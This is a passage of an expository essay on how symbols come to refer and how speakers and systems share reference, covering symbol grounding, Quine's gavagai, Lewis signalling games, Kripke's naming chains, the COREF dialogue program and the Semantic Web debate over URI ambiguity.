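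Christiansen and Chater's other main objection was about words for things that do not exist, such as "unicorn", since no detector can learn to respond to unicorns. Harnad proposed defining such words using grounded ones, as he had done with "zebra". He thought this worked even for a "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes whenever anybody tries to observe or measure it.

Christiansen and Chater thought this solution had an absurd consequence. If a word gets its meaning either from a definition or from real examples, every meaningful word without a definition must refer to something that exists. We could discover what the world contains just by looking for words without definitions. They argued that the only way to avoid this was to suppose that every word has a definition, but psychologists had found that few everyday concepts do. A defender of Harnad could reply that we cannot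 tell from language alone whether a word has meaning. If a word has neither a definition nor any examples, perhaps it only seemed to mean something. The problem of error is harder to avoid, because it affects words like "cat" that everybody agrees are meaningful.

Harnad was right that a unique interpretation would not make a symbol's meaning belong to the system. But connecting a symbol to the senses does not explain what it refers to, as Christiansen and Chater argued, and Harnad's reply about mushrooms does not address that question.

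### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers also use the word "grounding" for several different things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it is about. For example, it links the word "Paris", or a map of Paris, to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding links a representation to others that come from perception and movement. The word "football" might have links to the sound of a kick and the feeling of kicking.
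- Relational grounding links words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to reach a shared understanding, for instance by asking someone to repeat a garbled remark.
- Epistemic grounding links words to a store of information. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, searched a collection of medical facts and rules to suggest what disease a patient had.

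Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem. A store of medical facts consists of more symbols, whose reference would also need explaining. Speakers who reach a shared understanding rely on words and thoughts that already mean something. Links between words only connect them to other words, and an indefinite number of networks of representations could be equally coherent, so something besides coherence must explain why ours fits the world. Newman made much the same objection to Russell when he argued that we learn almost nothing about the world from structure alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

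They classify Harnad's proposal as sensorimotor grounding. It links the name "horse" to iconic and categorical representations, but we still have to explain how those representations connect to horses. This criticism is a little unfair to Harnad, who included the path from real objects to the senses. But the robot has such a path from cats to Q, and that path was not enough to single out cats.

A thought experiment separates sensorimotor from referential grounding more sharply. In it, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and engineers train a neural network to predict what comes next in the recordings. The network would have extremely rich links between words, sights and movements, but it would have learned only from data that people produced through their own dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these links alone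 would not make the network's states refer to anything.

Their account of referential grounding combines Dretske's idea with Millikan's. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carried that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected it for doing so, so smoke from a smoke machine is not a false signal. Some cells in the brain's visual system, by contrast, evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent what is there if they fire when there is no edge.

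On this account, Q can refer to cats because it carries information about them and the makers kept the network for that reason. This explains why feeding the fox is a mistake. But the account does not settle whether Q refers to cats or to pets if information about either would have served the makers equally well.

In a later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a trained network's states may have contents that do not match human concepts, because its training rewards different things than human life does. The robot's makers rewarded it for getting certain animals fed, and it may have learned to track a group of animals that people have never had a reason to name. In that case none of the candidates we have considered would be right, and English would have no word for what Q refers to.

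## How do two speakers come to refer to the same thing?

So far each symbol has had only one user. Suppose a paint company has one robot in its shop and another in its warehouse, and the two can send each other messages. The company sells paints numbered 1 to 100, which run gradually from green to blue. Each robot has a camera and a network that writes GREEN or BLUE when shown a paint chip. The shop robot writes BLUE for every chip from 51 upwards, and the warehouse robot for every chip from 59 upwards.

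Both robots' symbols are grounded, since the cameras connect them to the chips without a reader's help. But the robots disagree about the eight chips from 51 to 58. If the warehouse robot asks for a blue chip and the shop robot picks one of its 50 at random, there is a 16 per cent chance that the warehouse robot will classify the chip as green. When the shop robot asks for a blue chip, nothing goes wrong, because the warehouse robot picks one from 59 upwards, and the shop robot classifies all of those as blue too.

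Grounding relates one user's symbol to the world, while shared reference is a relation between users who use a symbol for the same thing. If BLUE refers to the chips that make a robot write it, and different chips make two robots write it, each robot's BLUE is grounded but the robots do not share its reference.

People can also refer to the same thing when some of them cannot recognise it. *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (DeVault, Oved and Stone, 2006) discusses Putnam's example of a person who cannot tell elms from beeches. When this person asks a gardener "Is that an elm?", the question is about elms, even if the person has never seen one. Only the gardener can recognise an elm, but both are talking about the same kind of tree.

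### Agreeing on every sentence

We can't always tell whether two people share a referent by checking which sentences they accept. The housemates who used "a" for two different Anns will both accept "Rab" if both Anns are taller than Bob. They may notice the mistake when one of them writes that a has moved out, but the permutation proof showed that their words could have different referents even if they agreed on every sentence.

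In Quine's best-known example, a linguist visits a speaker of a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" on different occasions, and the speaker agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees otherwise. This is good evidence that the whole remark amounts to "There's a rabbit", but it is less clear what the word refers to. According to *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008), Quine held that it could refer equally well to rabbits, to brief slices of a rabbit's life or to undetached rabbit parts. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also a rabbit slice and some undetached rabbit parts.

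Pointing does not settle what a word refers to, because a person who points at a rabbit also points at a slice and a part of one. A linguist translating "gavagai" could point at the ears, then at the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to refer to the whole animal, since ears and tail are different parts. But the linguist also had to translate the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" referred to parts.

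A more promising test combines words. Suppose the speaker will not apply the words for "white" and "gavagai" together to a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" referred to rabbit parts, the tail would be a white gavagai, so the speaker should apply both words. A defender of Quine can answer that the word translated as "white" means "part of a white animal", but the word would then need another meaning when the speaker describes a white stone with a brown stripe. Williams reports that Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor offered counterexamples to Quine's claim and that other philosophers suggested ways to repair it.

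*Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination* points out that rabbits and undetached rabbit parts have the same effects, so we could know all the causal facts and still not know which of them a speaker meant.

In practice a linguist assumes that other people, like speakers of English, are more likely to have a short word for rabbits than for rabbit slices. This assumption about human minds is sensible, but the speaker's answers do not prove it. For many purposes the difference in reference matters little, since two hunters will go after the same animal even if one's word refers to rabbits and the other's to undetached rabbit parts.

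### Signals without a prior language

Hunters can learn to coordinate before they share a language, and so can animals. *Signaling games* (Witzel, 2010) gives the example of vervet monkeys, which cough when they see an eagle and bark when they see a leopard. Monkeys that hear the cough hide in the undergrowth, and those that hear the bark climb a tree.

In 1969 Lewis described a simple game that shows how signals like these could work, and Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, studied how players might learn it. Suppose Ann is upstairs, where she can see whether the cat is waiting at the front door or the back door. Bob is downstairs and cannot see the cat. Ann can knock on the floor once or twice, and Bob then opens one of the doors. Both are pleased if he opens the right one. The cat is equally likely to be at either door, and the knocks have no meaning at first.

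Ann can knock once or twice for each door, and Bob can open either door for each signal, so each has four strategies and there are 16 pairs. The table shows how often Bob lets the cat in.

| Ann's strategy | Bob: one knock front, two back | Bob: one knock back, two front | Bob: always front | Bob: always back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One knock for front, two for back | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two knocks for front, one for back | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
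| Always one knock | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always two knocks | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lewis called the two perfect pairs signalling systems. Swapping one knock and two knocks in both players' strategies turns either system into the other. The two systems work equally well, so which one Ann and Bob use is a matter of convention.

They can learn a convention by trial and error, without planning it in advance. Skyrms describes a way to do this using urns of coloured balls. Ann has one urn for each door, and Bob has one for each signal. Each urn starts with two balls, one for each thing its owner could do. When Ann sees the cat, she draws a ball from the urn for that door to decide how many times to knock. Bob draws from the urn for the signal he hears to decide which door to open. They put the balls back, and if Bob opened the right door, each adds another ball of the kind they drew to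 the same urn.

Suppose that on the first day the cat is at the front, Ann knocks once and Bob opens the front door. The next time the cat is there, Ann will knock once with probability 2/3, and if she does, Bob will open the front door with probability 2/3. She will knock twice with probability 1/3, and then he will open the front door half the time. The chance of success is 4/9 + 1/6, or about 61 per cent, up from 50. Mathematicians have proved that in this two-door game, players who keep learning like this will end up with a signalling system with probability 1.

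Learning and evolution do not always produce informative signals. If the cat is at the front door nine times out of ten, Bob can do well by always opening that door. While Ann is still knocking at random, he would be right only half the time if he listened to her. But if Bob never listens, Ann has no reason to knock informatively. Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that when one state is more common than the other, an evolving population can get stuck with signals that carry no information, and that this becomes more likely as the difference grows.

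The number of signals also matters. If the cat sometimes waits at a third door and Ann still has only two signals, they succeed at most two thirds of the time. With three signals and two doors, simulated players often keep two signals for the same door, like synonyms in a language.

Perfect success determines which signal goes with which door and what Bob does when he hears it, but not whether one knock means "the cat is at the front door" or "open the front door". Skyrms treats these as two kinds of information, one about what the sender saw and the other about what the receiver will do. Both are complete in a signalling system, but they are also complete when Bob always opens the wrong door, so the amount of information in a signal does not show whether the players understand each other.

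Success in the game also doesn't show whether the knock is about a cat, a pet or undetached cat parts. The game has only two states, and whoever sets up the game chooses how to describe them. Lewis's game explains how people can coordinate signals without already sharing a language, but it doesn't answer Quine's question of which of these things a signal refers to.

### Adjusting a colour word

Researchers have built artificial agents that have to solve both problems, connecting symbols to the world and agreeing on them. In *The grounding and sharing of symbols*, Cangelosi uses "physical symbol grounding" for the way each agent links things in the world to its own categories, and "social symbol grounding" for the negotiation by which a group chooses shared words and their meanings. The first is close to what we have called grounding, while the second aims at shared reference.

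Luc Steels, the roboticist who announced that the grounding problem was solved, worked on both parts with Tony Belpaeme. In 2005 they simulated a population of agents that learned colour categories by playing a language game. As DeVault and colleagues describe the method, each agent links a word to several alternative detectors and gives each link a weight. The agent strengthens the link it used when communication succeeds and weakens it when communication fails.

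The warehouse robot could use this method. Suppose it links BLUE to two detectors, one with weight 0.6 that responds to chips from 59 upwards and one with weight 0.4 that responds to chips from 51 upwards. It always uses the detector with the greater weight. The shop robot asks it to find the blue chip in a tray that contains chips 20 and 53. The warehouse robot finds no blue chip, so it moves 0.1 of weight from the detector it used to the other. After a second such failure, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so it uses the other detector and draws the boundary in the same place as the shop robot.

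DeVault and colleagues object that the simulation treats all failures of communication alike. An agent that is right but misunderstood makes the same kind of adjustment as an agent that is wrong. This may not matter for the boundary between green and blue, where the only thing to get right may be how other people use the words. It matters more for trees. If everybody in a village mistakes a certain beech for an elm, they will all be wrong when they call it an elm, even though they understand one another perfectly.

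### Names and experts

The cat game depends on Ann and Bob finding out each time whether they succeeded. But people share names for many things they have never encountered together, including people who died long ago. *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination* summarises Kripke's explanation, which is that a name refers through a chain of communication. Somebody first gives the name to an object, which Kripke called a baptism. Others learn the name from that person and pass it on, and each new user refers to the same object.

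People can use a name to refer to someone even when they are badly informed about that person. Someone may wrongly believe that Columbus was the first person to realise that the Earth is round. When this person says "Columbus", the name still refers to Columbus, not to whoever realised it first. Keith Donnellan argued similarly, using the example of a child who remembers Tom only as a man at a party the child's parents gave. Many men have been to the parents' parties, but the child can still use the name to refer to Tom.

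Chains also explain what went wrong with the two Anns. One housemate's chain led back to the Ann upstairs and the other's to the Ann who had moved out. For the two to share a referent, their uses of "a" had to lead back to the same person, but the housemates didn't have to agree about anything else.

A name may refer to something other than what the speaker is trying to talk about. Suppose Cal sees Bob in the distance, mistakes him for Ann and says "Ann is home early". Kripke would say that the semantic reference of the name is Ann, while the speaker's reference, on one way of understanding it, is Bob. If Cal's friend also sees Bob and replies "Yes, he is", they are both talking about Bob, even though Cal used the wrong name.

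Putnam gave a similar account of words for kinds of things, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Some members of a community can recognise elms, and the others borrow the word's reference from them. DeVault and colleagues compare this to ancestry. A woman is somebody's great-grandmother because of a series of past events involving several people, and the descendant does not have to know about any of them.

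These accounts explain how reference spreads better than they explain how it starts. A baptism can use a description, as when Le Verrier named Neptune as the planet causing certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. But, like Lewis's detective, he needed words that already referred to something. Pointing at a rabbit does not need other words, but it leaves open whether the name is for the rabbit or one of its parts. A name's reference can also change as it is passed on. Suppose a new housemate mistakes Ann's sister for Ann, and the old housemates gradually move out. After a few years, everyone in the house may use "Ann" for the sister, even though the chain leads back to Ann. Kripke's account therefore needs some condition on how users pass on a name, in addition to the history of who heard it from whom.

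### A program that ignored a correction

DeVault and colleagues used their own dialogue program, COREF, to ask what a speaker has to do to borrow a meaning. COREF tries to get a user to pick out one of four objects on a shared display. In their example, the target is a solid red rectangle that is nearly square, and COREF calls it a square. The user asks whether COREF means a rectangle, and COREF answers no. After more confusion, the user says there is no square. COREF ignores this and adds that the square is solid.

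COREF counts a rectangle as a square if its length divided by its width is no more than 1 plus a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the target is 10.5 centimetres by 10. The ratio is 1.05, so COREF classifies it as a square. It seems wrong to say that COREF means what the user means by "square", but DeVault and colleagues reject three obvious explanations:

- COREF does not have a correct description of squares. But people can refer to elms with an incomplete or false description of them.
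- COREF cannot reliably tell squares from other shapes. But people who cannot tell elms from beeches can still ask about elms.
- COREF has never perceived a square, because its programmers gave it a description of the display instead of a camera. But people can refer to elms without having seen one.

They conclude that COREF lacks a commitment to keep its use of the word in line with other people's. They call the alternative societal grounding, using "grounding" in a different sense from ours. An agent's symbol has societal grounding in elms if the agent meets two conditions. First, it must either have perceived elms and linked the symbol to them, or use the symbol to mean what another speaker meant by a word, where that speaker meant elms. Second, it must treat what it sees and what others tell it as evidence about elms, and try to reconcile this evidence with its own beliefs and detectors.

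DeVault and colleagues sketched how a better version of COREF would handle the conversation, but they had not built it. When the user said there was no square, the program would ask whether the solid one was a square. When the user said no, it would lower its tolerance, to below 0.05 in our example, and describe the target as the solid one instead.

On this view the program means the same thing by "square" before and after the correction. If the word meant whatever the detector accepted, lowering the tolerance would change its meaning instead of correcting a mistake. Similarly, if each paint robot treats its boundary as a guess about what the company means by "blue", the two disagree about chip 53 and at least one of them is wrong. If neither does, they just use the same word for different sets of chips.

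The argument depends on a single example, COREF's conversation, and on readers sharing the intuition that COREF does not mean "square". DeVault and colleagues still make a good case that perception is not enough for a speaker to mean what others mean. They also say that perception is not necessary, but this is true only of the individual speaker. Each chain of borrowing still has to end with somebody who has perceived the thing, so the community needs what we have called grounding. They also leave open what a program should do when two users apply a word differently, which could mean either that one user is wrong or that the word has two meanings.

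### Correcting and negotiating

People often correct each other in conversation. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, cites a study of several languages in which speakers tried to repair a problem in the conversation about once every 1.4 minutes. In another study, about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to a repair.

Schlangen thinks this is because language consists of norms, which are standards for doing things right. If you see a tiger, you ought to believe that there is a tiger. If you believe this, you ought to believe that there is an animal with four legs. And if you want to tell somebody in English, you ought to say "There is a tiger". A program that captions photographs may produce the right words for most pictures of tigers. Schlangen calls this norm conformance. Norm participation also requires speakers to be able to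 give the norms as reasons, ask others for their reasons and challenge them. You could reply to someone who shouts "tiger" that it is only a large tabby cat, or you could ask who decided that people should use the word that way.

Some challenges are about the norm itself. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruits or vegetables for tax purposes. Everyone in the dispute could recognise a tomato, but they disagreed about how to classify it. Biologists classify tomatoes as fruits, but the court ruled that they were vegetables because people use them that way.

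Schlangen considers the objection that a program with high enough accuracy would never need correcting, so conformance and participation would look the same. He replies that this assumes there is a single correct set of norms for the program to learn. There probably isn't one for a word like "weed", because people have reasons for disagreeing about which plants are weeds. This reply is good for "weed" but weaker for words like "tiger", where experts agree on nearly every case.

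When Schlangen says that participation grounds language, he means that language depends on a community of users, not that participation connects symbols to things. Participation helps people keep a shared referent and recover it when they lose it, but it can hardly create all shared reference, because people have to be talking about the same tomatoes before they can argue about what to call them.

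Correction never makes two people's beliefs exactly alike. This is a serious problem for theories on which a word's meaning depends on its links to all the speaker's other words and beliefs. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, on such theories, no two people ever mean the same thing. Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, accepts this conclusion but thinks it does little harm. Speakers can ignore small misunderstandings and reduce larger ones by negotiating, so they almost never communicate perfectly but almost always come close. He quotes Bertrand Russell's example of Piccadilly, a London street whose name means something different to people who have walked along it than to people who have only heard of it.

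Negotiation may be enough to make such differences harmless, but the Londoner and the foreigner already share a referent, since both use "Piccadilly" for the same street. Rapaport's theory concerns how words relate to one another and to ideas in a speaker's mind. Negotiation can make two speakers' networks of ideas more alike, but Newman's objection to Russell suggests that even identical networks would not show that both speakers were talking about the street.

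### Words that other minds can translate

Children often learn a new word from one or two examples, although any example fits many possible meanings. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, use this fact to argue that words can have only a small range of meanings. Three pixels, each black or white, can form 8 pictures, and there are 256 ways to divide those pictures into ones a word applies to and ones it does not. A child who considered all 256 equally likely would have to see all 8 pictures labelled to be sure of the word's meaning. For pictures of a million pixels, the child would need 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

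This shows that children must strongly favour some meanings over others from the start. It does not rule out the other meanings, since a child might still learn one of them from enough examples.

In a project they call interoperable semantics, Wentworth and Lorell look for a set of possible meanings that is rich enough for most everyday words, small enough for children to learn a word from a few examples, and of a kind that two minds can translate between. On their view, a word picks out something in a speaker's model of the world, and the difficulty is that another speaker's model may have quite different parts.

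In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*, they prove when translation is guaranteed. A latent is a quantity that somebody does not observe directly but uses to explain what they observe. Suppose a dealer repeatedly tosses a coin to choose red or black, then puts a card of that colour in each of two envelopes. Each card also has a number from 1 to 10, which the dealer chooses separately at random. Ann explains what she finds with a latent, the colour that the dealer chose. It meets two conditions:

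- Mediation: once Ann knows the colour, looking at one card tells her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: she can work out the colour from either card alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Suppose that Bob makes the same predictions about the cards as Ann, and that his latent satisfies mediation. Then, by the theorem, Ann's latent is a function of Bob's, so each value of his latent goes with only one colour. This is because mediation makes the two cards independent given any value of Bob's latent. But each card shows the colour, so the two cards' colours are also always equal. They can be both independent and always equal only if just one colour can occur for that value.

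Redundancy is necessary too. Suppose Ann's latent were the colour together with the number on the left card, while Bob's might be the whole right card. Both would satisfy mediation, but nobody could work out the number on the left card from Bob's latent, so Ann could no longer be sure of a translation.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a version of the result still holds when the two conditions are only approximately true, as they usually are in real examples. Temperature is one of their examples. Each small region of a gas at equilibrium has almost the same temperature, and once we know that temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of a distant one.

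The 2024 article had tried a similar idea on a well-known dataset of four measurements for each of about 150 irises. The same program sorted the flowers into clusters twice, from different starting points. The uncertainty about which cluster a flower belonged to was about 1.57 bits, roughly that of a choice between three equally likely options. Knowing a flower's cluster in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its cluster in the other, so the two runs had found nearly the same clusters.

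This is an easy test because both runs used the same program and measurements, whereas two people might pay attention to different features of a flower. The calculation of how closely the clusters should match also left out differences between the two models' predictions about new flowers. Wentworth and Lorell admitted that clusters like these are far too simple for most words. They sketched a richer model in which a noun like "teacup" picks out a cluster of shapes and "free fall" a cluster of movements, but did not explain which features of a shape should count.

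The theorem assumes that both speakers make the same predictions and divide what they observe into the same pieces. Natural latents also do not always exist. The paint chips run smoothly from green to blue, so there may be no natural latent that marks the boundary at 51 rather than 59. In that case the robots have to agree on a boundary by convention.

Wentworth continued the project with *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* (2026), which considers two very short programs that generate the same data in different ways. One program might describe a person in terms of physics and the other in terms of beliefs and plans. He argued that there should be a third program, nearly as short, that uses both descriptions, but said he did not yet have a complete theorem. Some readers objected that the third program might produce both descriptions and then use only one. He answered that this cannot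 happen if the two descriptions have nothing in common, because the program would then be too long.

*Natural Latents* begins with Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions but work differently inside. The paper gives good reason to think that some of what one person knows must be available to another. But "there is a rabbit here" and "there are undetached rabbit parts here" are true in exactly the same situations, so a latent that tracks one also tracks the other. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, speakers also have to find out which word goes with which latent. Ann and Bob could do this by trial and error, as they did with the knocks.

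## How do computer systems share names without a fixed interpretation?

Ann and Bob can settle on a signal because they find out each time whether the cat got in, but people who publish data on the Web often never learn how other people's programs use it. The Semantic Web project aims to publish data in a form that programs from many organisations can combine, so it needs names that all of them can use. Its designers argued for years about whether such a name could stand for exactly one thing.

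The names are URIs (uniform resource identifiers), strings that include web addresses but can also name things that are not on the Web. *In Defense of Ambiguity*, by Hayes and Halpin, recounts that the 1998 standard already allowed URIs for people, companies and printed books, and that a later version added abstract things such as numbers.

### Triples and their truth conditions

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the Web's main standards body, maintains the Resource Description Framework (RDF), the data language of the Semantic Web. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a candidate for the next version of the standard, defines the basic unit as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "Arden isIn Norland". Each of these words is short for a full URI. A set of triples is called a graph, which is true if all its triples are. RDF has no signs for "not" or "if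 … then".

W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026) defines truth in Tarski's way. Unlike in the toy language, a predicate refers to an object, and the interpretation assigns a set of pairs to that object. This lets people use "isIn" as a predicate in one triple and as the subject of another, for example to record who introduced it. As with "Rab", the triple "Arden isIn Norland" is true if the matching pair is in the set.

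One graph entails another if every interpretation that makes the first true also makes the second true. A program can therefore draw valid conclusions without a particular interpretation. W3C also proves that every graph is true under some interpretation. Suppose the domain contains a single object, every name refers to it, and the object's set of pairs contains the object paired with itself. Then "Arden isIn Norland" and "Norland isIn Arden" are both true, as is every other RDF statement.

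W3C makes an exception for numbers, dates and similar data. A program that recognises the URI for whole numbers must take "200000" to refer to the number 200,000. For nearly all other URIs, W3C leaves the referent undefined, and as in the 2014 version, the standard does not cover how they get their meanings in use. So we can still rearrange which cities the names refer to, as we did with Ann, Bob and Cal, provided that each numeral still refers to the same number.

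### One URI for two cities

Suppose a town hall and a regional transport authority both publish data about Arden and use the same URI for it. The town hall uses the URI for the municipality, while the transport authority uses it for the whole metropolitan area. The Grand Hotel is in a suburb outside the municipal boundary.

| Statement | Publisher | If "Arden" means the municipality | If "Arden" means the metropolitan area |
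|---|---|---|---|
| Arden is in Norland | Town hall | true | true |
| Arden has 200,000 inhabitants | Town hall | true | false |
| Every hotel in Arden pays the town's hotel tax | Town hall | true | false |
| Arden has 900,000 inhabitants | Transport authority | false | true |
| The Grand Hotel is in Arden | Transport authority | false | true |

RDF alone cannot express the rule about hotels, but OWL, a richer language built on RDF, can. Each publisher's statements are true on that publisher's reading.

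A travel website combines the data. Its program infers that the Grand Hotel is in Norland, which is true, and that the hotel pays the town's tax, which is false. The program has no basis for flagging the error, because RDF's semantics gives a URI the same referent wherever it occurs in a graph.

The conflict between the two population figures is easier to detect. If the data also states that a place has only one population, the program can report a contradiction, since the numerals have fixed referents and 200,000 is not 900,000. Two URIs, however, can refer to the same thing. If the town hall lists the mayor as the head of Arden, the transport authority lists its own director, and the data states that a place has only one head, the program would infer that the mayor and the director are the same person.

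### Berners-Lee and Hayes

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, wanted to prevent this kind of confusion. In a mailing-list exchange that Hayes (2007) quotes in his reply, Berners-Lee insisted that a URI could not identify both a document and a person. In his view, a URI, unlike a word, has an owner who may say what it stands for. The owner then tries to publish enough information for others to use the URI without ambiguity in practice, and anyone who uses it for something else is making an error. He compared this to plumbing and railways, where committees had agreed on standard pipe threads and a standard distance between the rails.

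Patrick Hayes, an artificial intelligence researcher who edited earlier versions of RDF's semantics, asked how the owner of a URI could tell anyone what it stands for. If he wanted one of his URIs to denote the planet Venus or his cat, he could only describe the thing and hope that readers understood. He argued that no finite ontology (a formal description of a subject) could determine a unique referent. The permutation proof supports this claim and also applies to infinitely long descriptions.

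Hayes (2003) explained that having no fixed interpretation is different from having two meanings at once, as "+" does when it stands for the addition of both whole numbers and real numbers. A URI has exactly one referent under any given interpretation. But he thought that in many cases there is no single correct interpretation, known or unknown, and that anyone who believes there is one should say what makes it correct.

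The two men were partly answering different questions. Berners-Lee proposed a rule for how people should use URIs, and people can follow a rule even if no description enforces it. Hayes asked what a description can determine. His question still matters for the rule, because people must be able to tell when they are breaking it. If the town hall had described Arden only as a city in Norland with a river and a cathedral, the transport authority could have read the description carefully and thought it was using the URI correctly.

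### Access and reference

Hayes gave a talk called *In Defense of Ambiguity* at a 2006 workshop and developed it into a paper with Harry Halpin. They traced much of the dispute to the word "identify", which people were using for two relations. A URI accesses something if it provides a causal path to that thing, as when a browser uses it to fetch a page. A URI refers to something if somebody uses it to mention that thing. A URI can refer to the Eiffel Tower and access a page about it, but it can't access the tower itself, because the tower can't be sent over a network.

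Their argument that most reference is ambiguous has three steps:

1. People can establish what a name refers to either by direct acquaintance, for instance by pointing, or by description.
2. Acquaintance works only for accessible things. Most of what people talk about, such as historical figures or the weather in Oaxaca, is not accessible, so they have to describe it.
3. A description always leaves some doubt about what it describes.

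Someone who hears the Eiffel Tower described as "the monument in Paris" may think of the Arc de Triomphe, and "the structure made by Gustave Eiffel" could also mean La Ruche, a lesser-known building. Adding detail can create more ambiguity. Some ontologies treat a person as something that keeps its identity through time, and others treat a person as a history extended over time. A program that confuses the two could infer that Berners-Lee is both 52 and 7 years old. Recording his mailbox doesn't require this distinction, but once an ontology makes it, his name has two possible referents.

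Hayes and Halpin also describe two English speakers who disagreed about whether a fitted carpet was in an office or part of it. After more than an hour they realised that one used "office" for a place people could inhabit, and the other for the space inside the walls. Until then the difference had never affected a conversation.

The second step of the argument infers too quickly what people can point at from what the network can deliver. Hayes and Halpin themselves describe people standing in front of the Eiffel Tower and saying "That is the Eiffel Tower", even though nobody can download it. Their conclusion fits programs that can only send each other symbols better than it fits the people who publish the data. But they are too optimistic in suggesting that an explicit naming convention could make reference to accessible things unambiguous. Quine's rabbit example shows that pointing also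 leaves doubt about what is being named. If I point at a web page and name it, I might be naming today's text or a page whose text changes every day.

One reply applies Kripke's account of names to URIs, with the URI's owner performing the "baptism" that fixes what it refers to. Hayes and Halpin answer that every link in Kripke's chain of speakers depends on someone successfully communicating what the name refers to. They use the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar", which may have named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo mistook it for the name of an island.

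### Booth's two steps

David Booth (2008), an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, thought the paper had missed a distinction. He divided the path from a URI to a thing into two steps. First, the URI leads to a set of assertions, much as a variable in a program leads to a definite location in memory. Then people interpret those assertions as being about something in the world. Booth agreed that the second step could never be completely unambiguous, but he thought the first could be unambiguous and had to be. The standards for the Semantic Web could control only the first step.

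In our example, the town hall could publish a document at Arden's URI stating that the URI refers to the municipality and listing its districts. Every program that used the URI would fetch the same document. Access therefore helps people share a referent, because the network can deliver a common description even though it cannot deliver the city. If other people needed to talk about the metropolitan area, they could create a second URI. Booth pointed out that three people called David Booth worked at his company, and that separate URIs for them would be much more useful than a shared one.

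This is good engineering advice, but it doesn't explain how symbols refer to things. Booth's first step connects symbols to more symbols, and Lewis had objected to Markerese for doing only that.

Booth also found a logical fault in a remedy that Hayes and Halpin proposed. They wanted publishers to use a triple such as "EiffelTower describedBy ThisPage" to mark a URI as a name for something off the Web. Booth objected that this triple is about the tower, not its URI. If "TourEiffel" refers to the same tower, "TourEiffel describedBy ThisPage" has the same truth conditions. To state what a URI refers to, we have to mention the URI itself, just as we put quotation marks around "a" to write that "a" refers to Ann.

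### Does inference need a unique referent?

The argument was still going on in 2011. Berners-Lee did not want a birth certificate and a lightbulb to share a URI, because a reader who learned that the thing expired in 2015 would not know which one was meant. Booth replied that only some programs need to distinguish them. Similarly, a program can use one name for both LED and filament bulbs unless it has to calculate how much power they use. On this view, whether a name is ambiguous depends on what it is used for.

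Hayes had made a similar point in May 2003, in answer to a proposal that people could often reduce ambiguity as far as necessary. He asked why they should reduce it at all. Two people can agree that they love Paris without agreeing on its boundaries, but the boundaries may matter to someone who needs permission to dig a sewer there.

Klyne (2011) argued more generally that people needed reliable inference, and that this did not depend on unambiguous reference. If a graph entails a conclusion, the conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes the graph true. So if the graph is true under the interpretation you have in mind, the conclusion is too. This holds even if you can't specify that interpretation and the program has no way to identify it.

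Klyne's argument is valid, and it explains why the travel website was right that the Grand Hotel is in Norland. The premises, that the hotel is in Arden and that Arden is in Norland, are both true if "Arden" means the metropolitan area. But the argument requires a single interpretation that makes all the premises true and that somebody has in mind. The website's conclusion about the hotel tax depends on one premise that is true only of the municipality and another that is true only of the metropolitan area. The inference is still valid, since the conclusion would be true if both premises were true of the same Arden, but neither publisher has in mind an interpretation under which they are.

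Hayes was right to say in his 2006 talk that ambiguity does not affect inference, if he meant that it does not change which inferences are valid. But it does affect whether people can safely combine data. A single publisher can leave a referent unspecified and still trust the program's conclusions, but when two publishers combine their data, their referents must also agree closely enough for the premises being combined.

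At the same workshop, Peter Patel-Schneider, then at Bell Labs, proposed that a program rely on other people's statements only if it explicitly imports them. According to the *Summary of IRW Workshop*, he wanted to let people disagree about a URI without having to accept everything its owner published. This would stop the website from taking in the tax rule by accident, but it would not help if the staff chose to import both sets of data without realising that the publishers meant different things by "Arden".

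### What the programs share

Hayes also said in the talk that, with a few exceptions, the languages of the Semantic Web would work exactly the same way if their identifiers were not URIs and the Web did not exist. We could replace Arden's URI with the same random string in both databases, and the website's program would still infer that the Grand Hotel pays the tax. Henry Thompson, who chaired the workshop, worried that if Hayes was right, nothing would distinguish the Semantic Web from older work in artificial intelligence that had failed. He thought URIs had to provide more than uniqueness.

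People can also look up a URI and read what its owner wrote, but programs need only the same strings and the same rules of inference. In its current semantics, W3C uses "denotes" for the relation between a name and its referent under an interpretation, and "identifies" for a naming relation established outside the semantics. In 2007, Berners-Lee treated the two words as equivalent.

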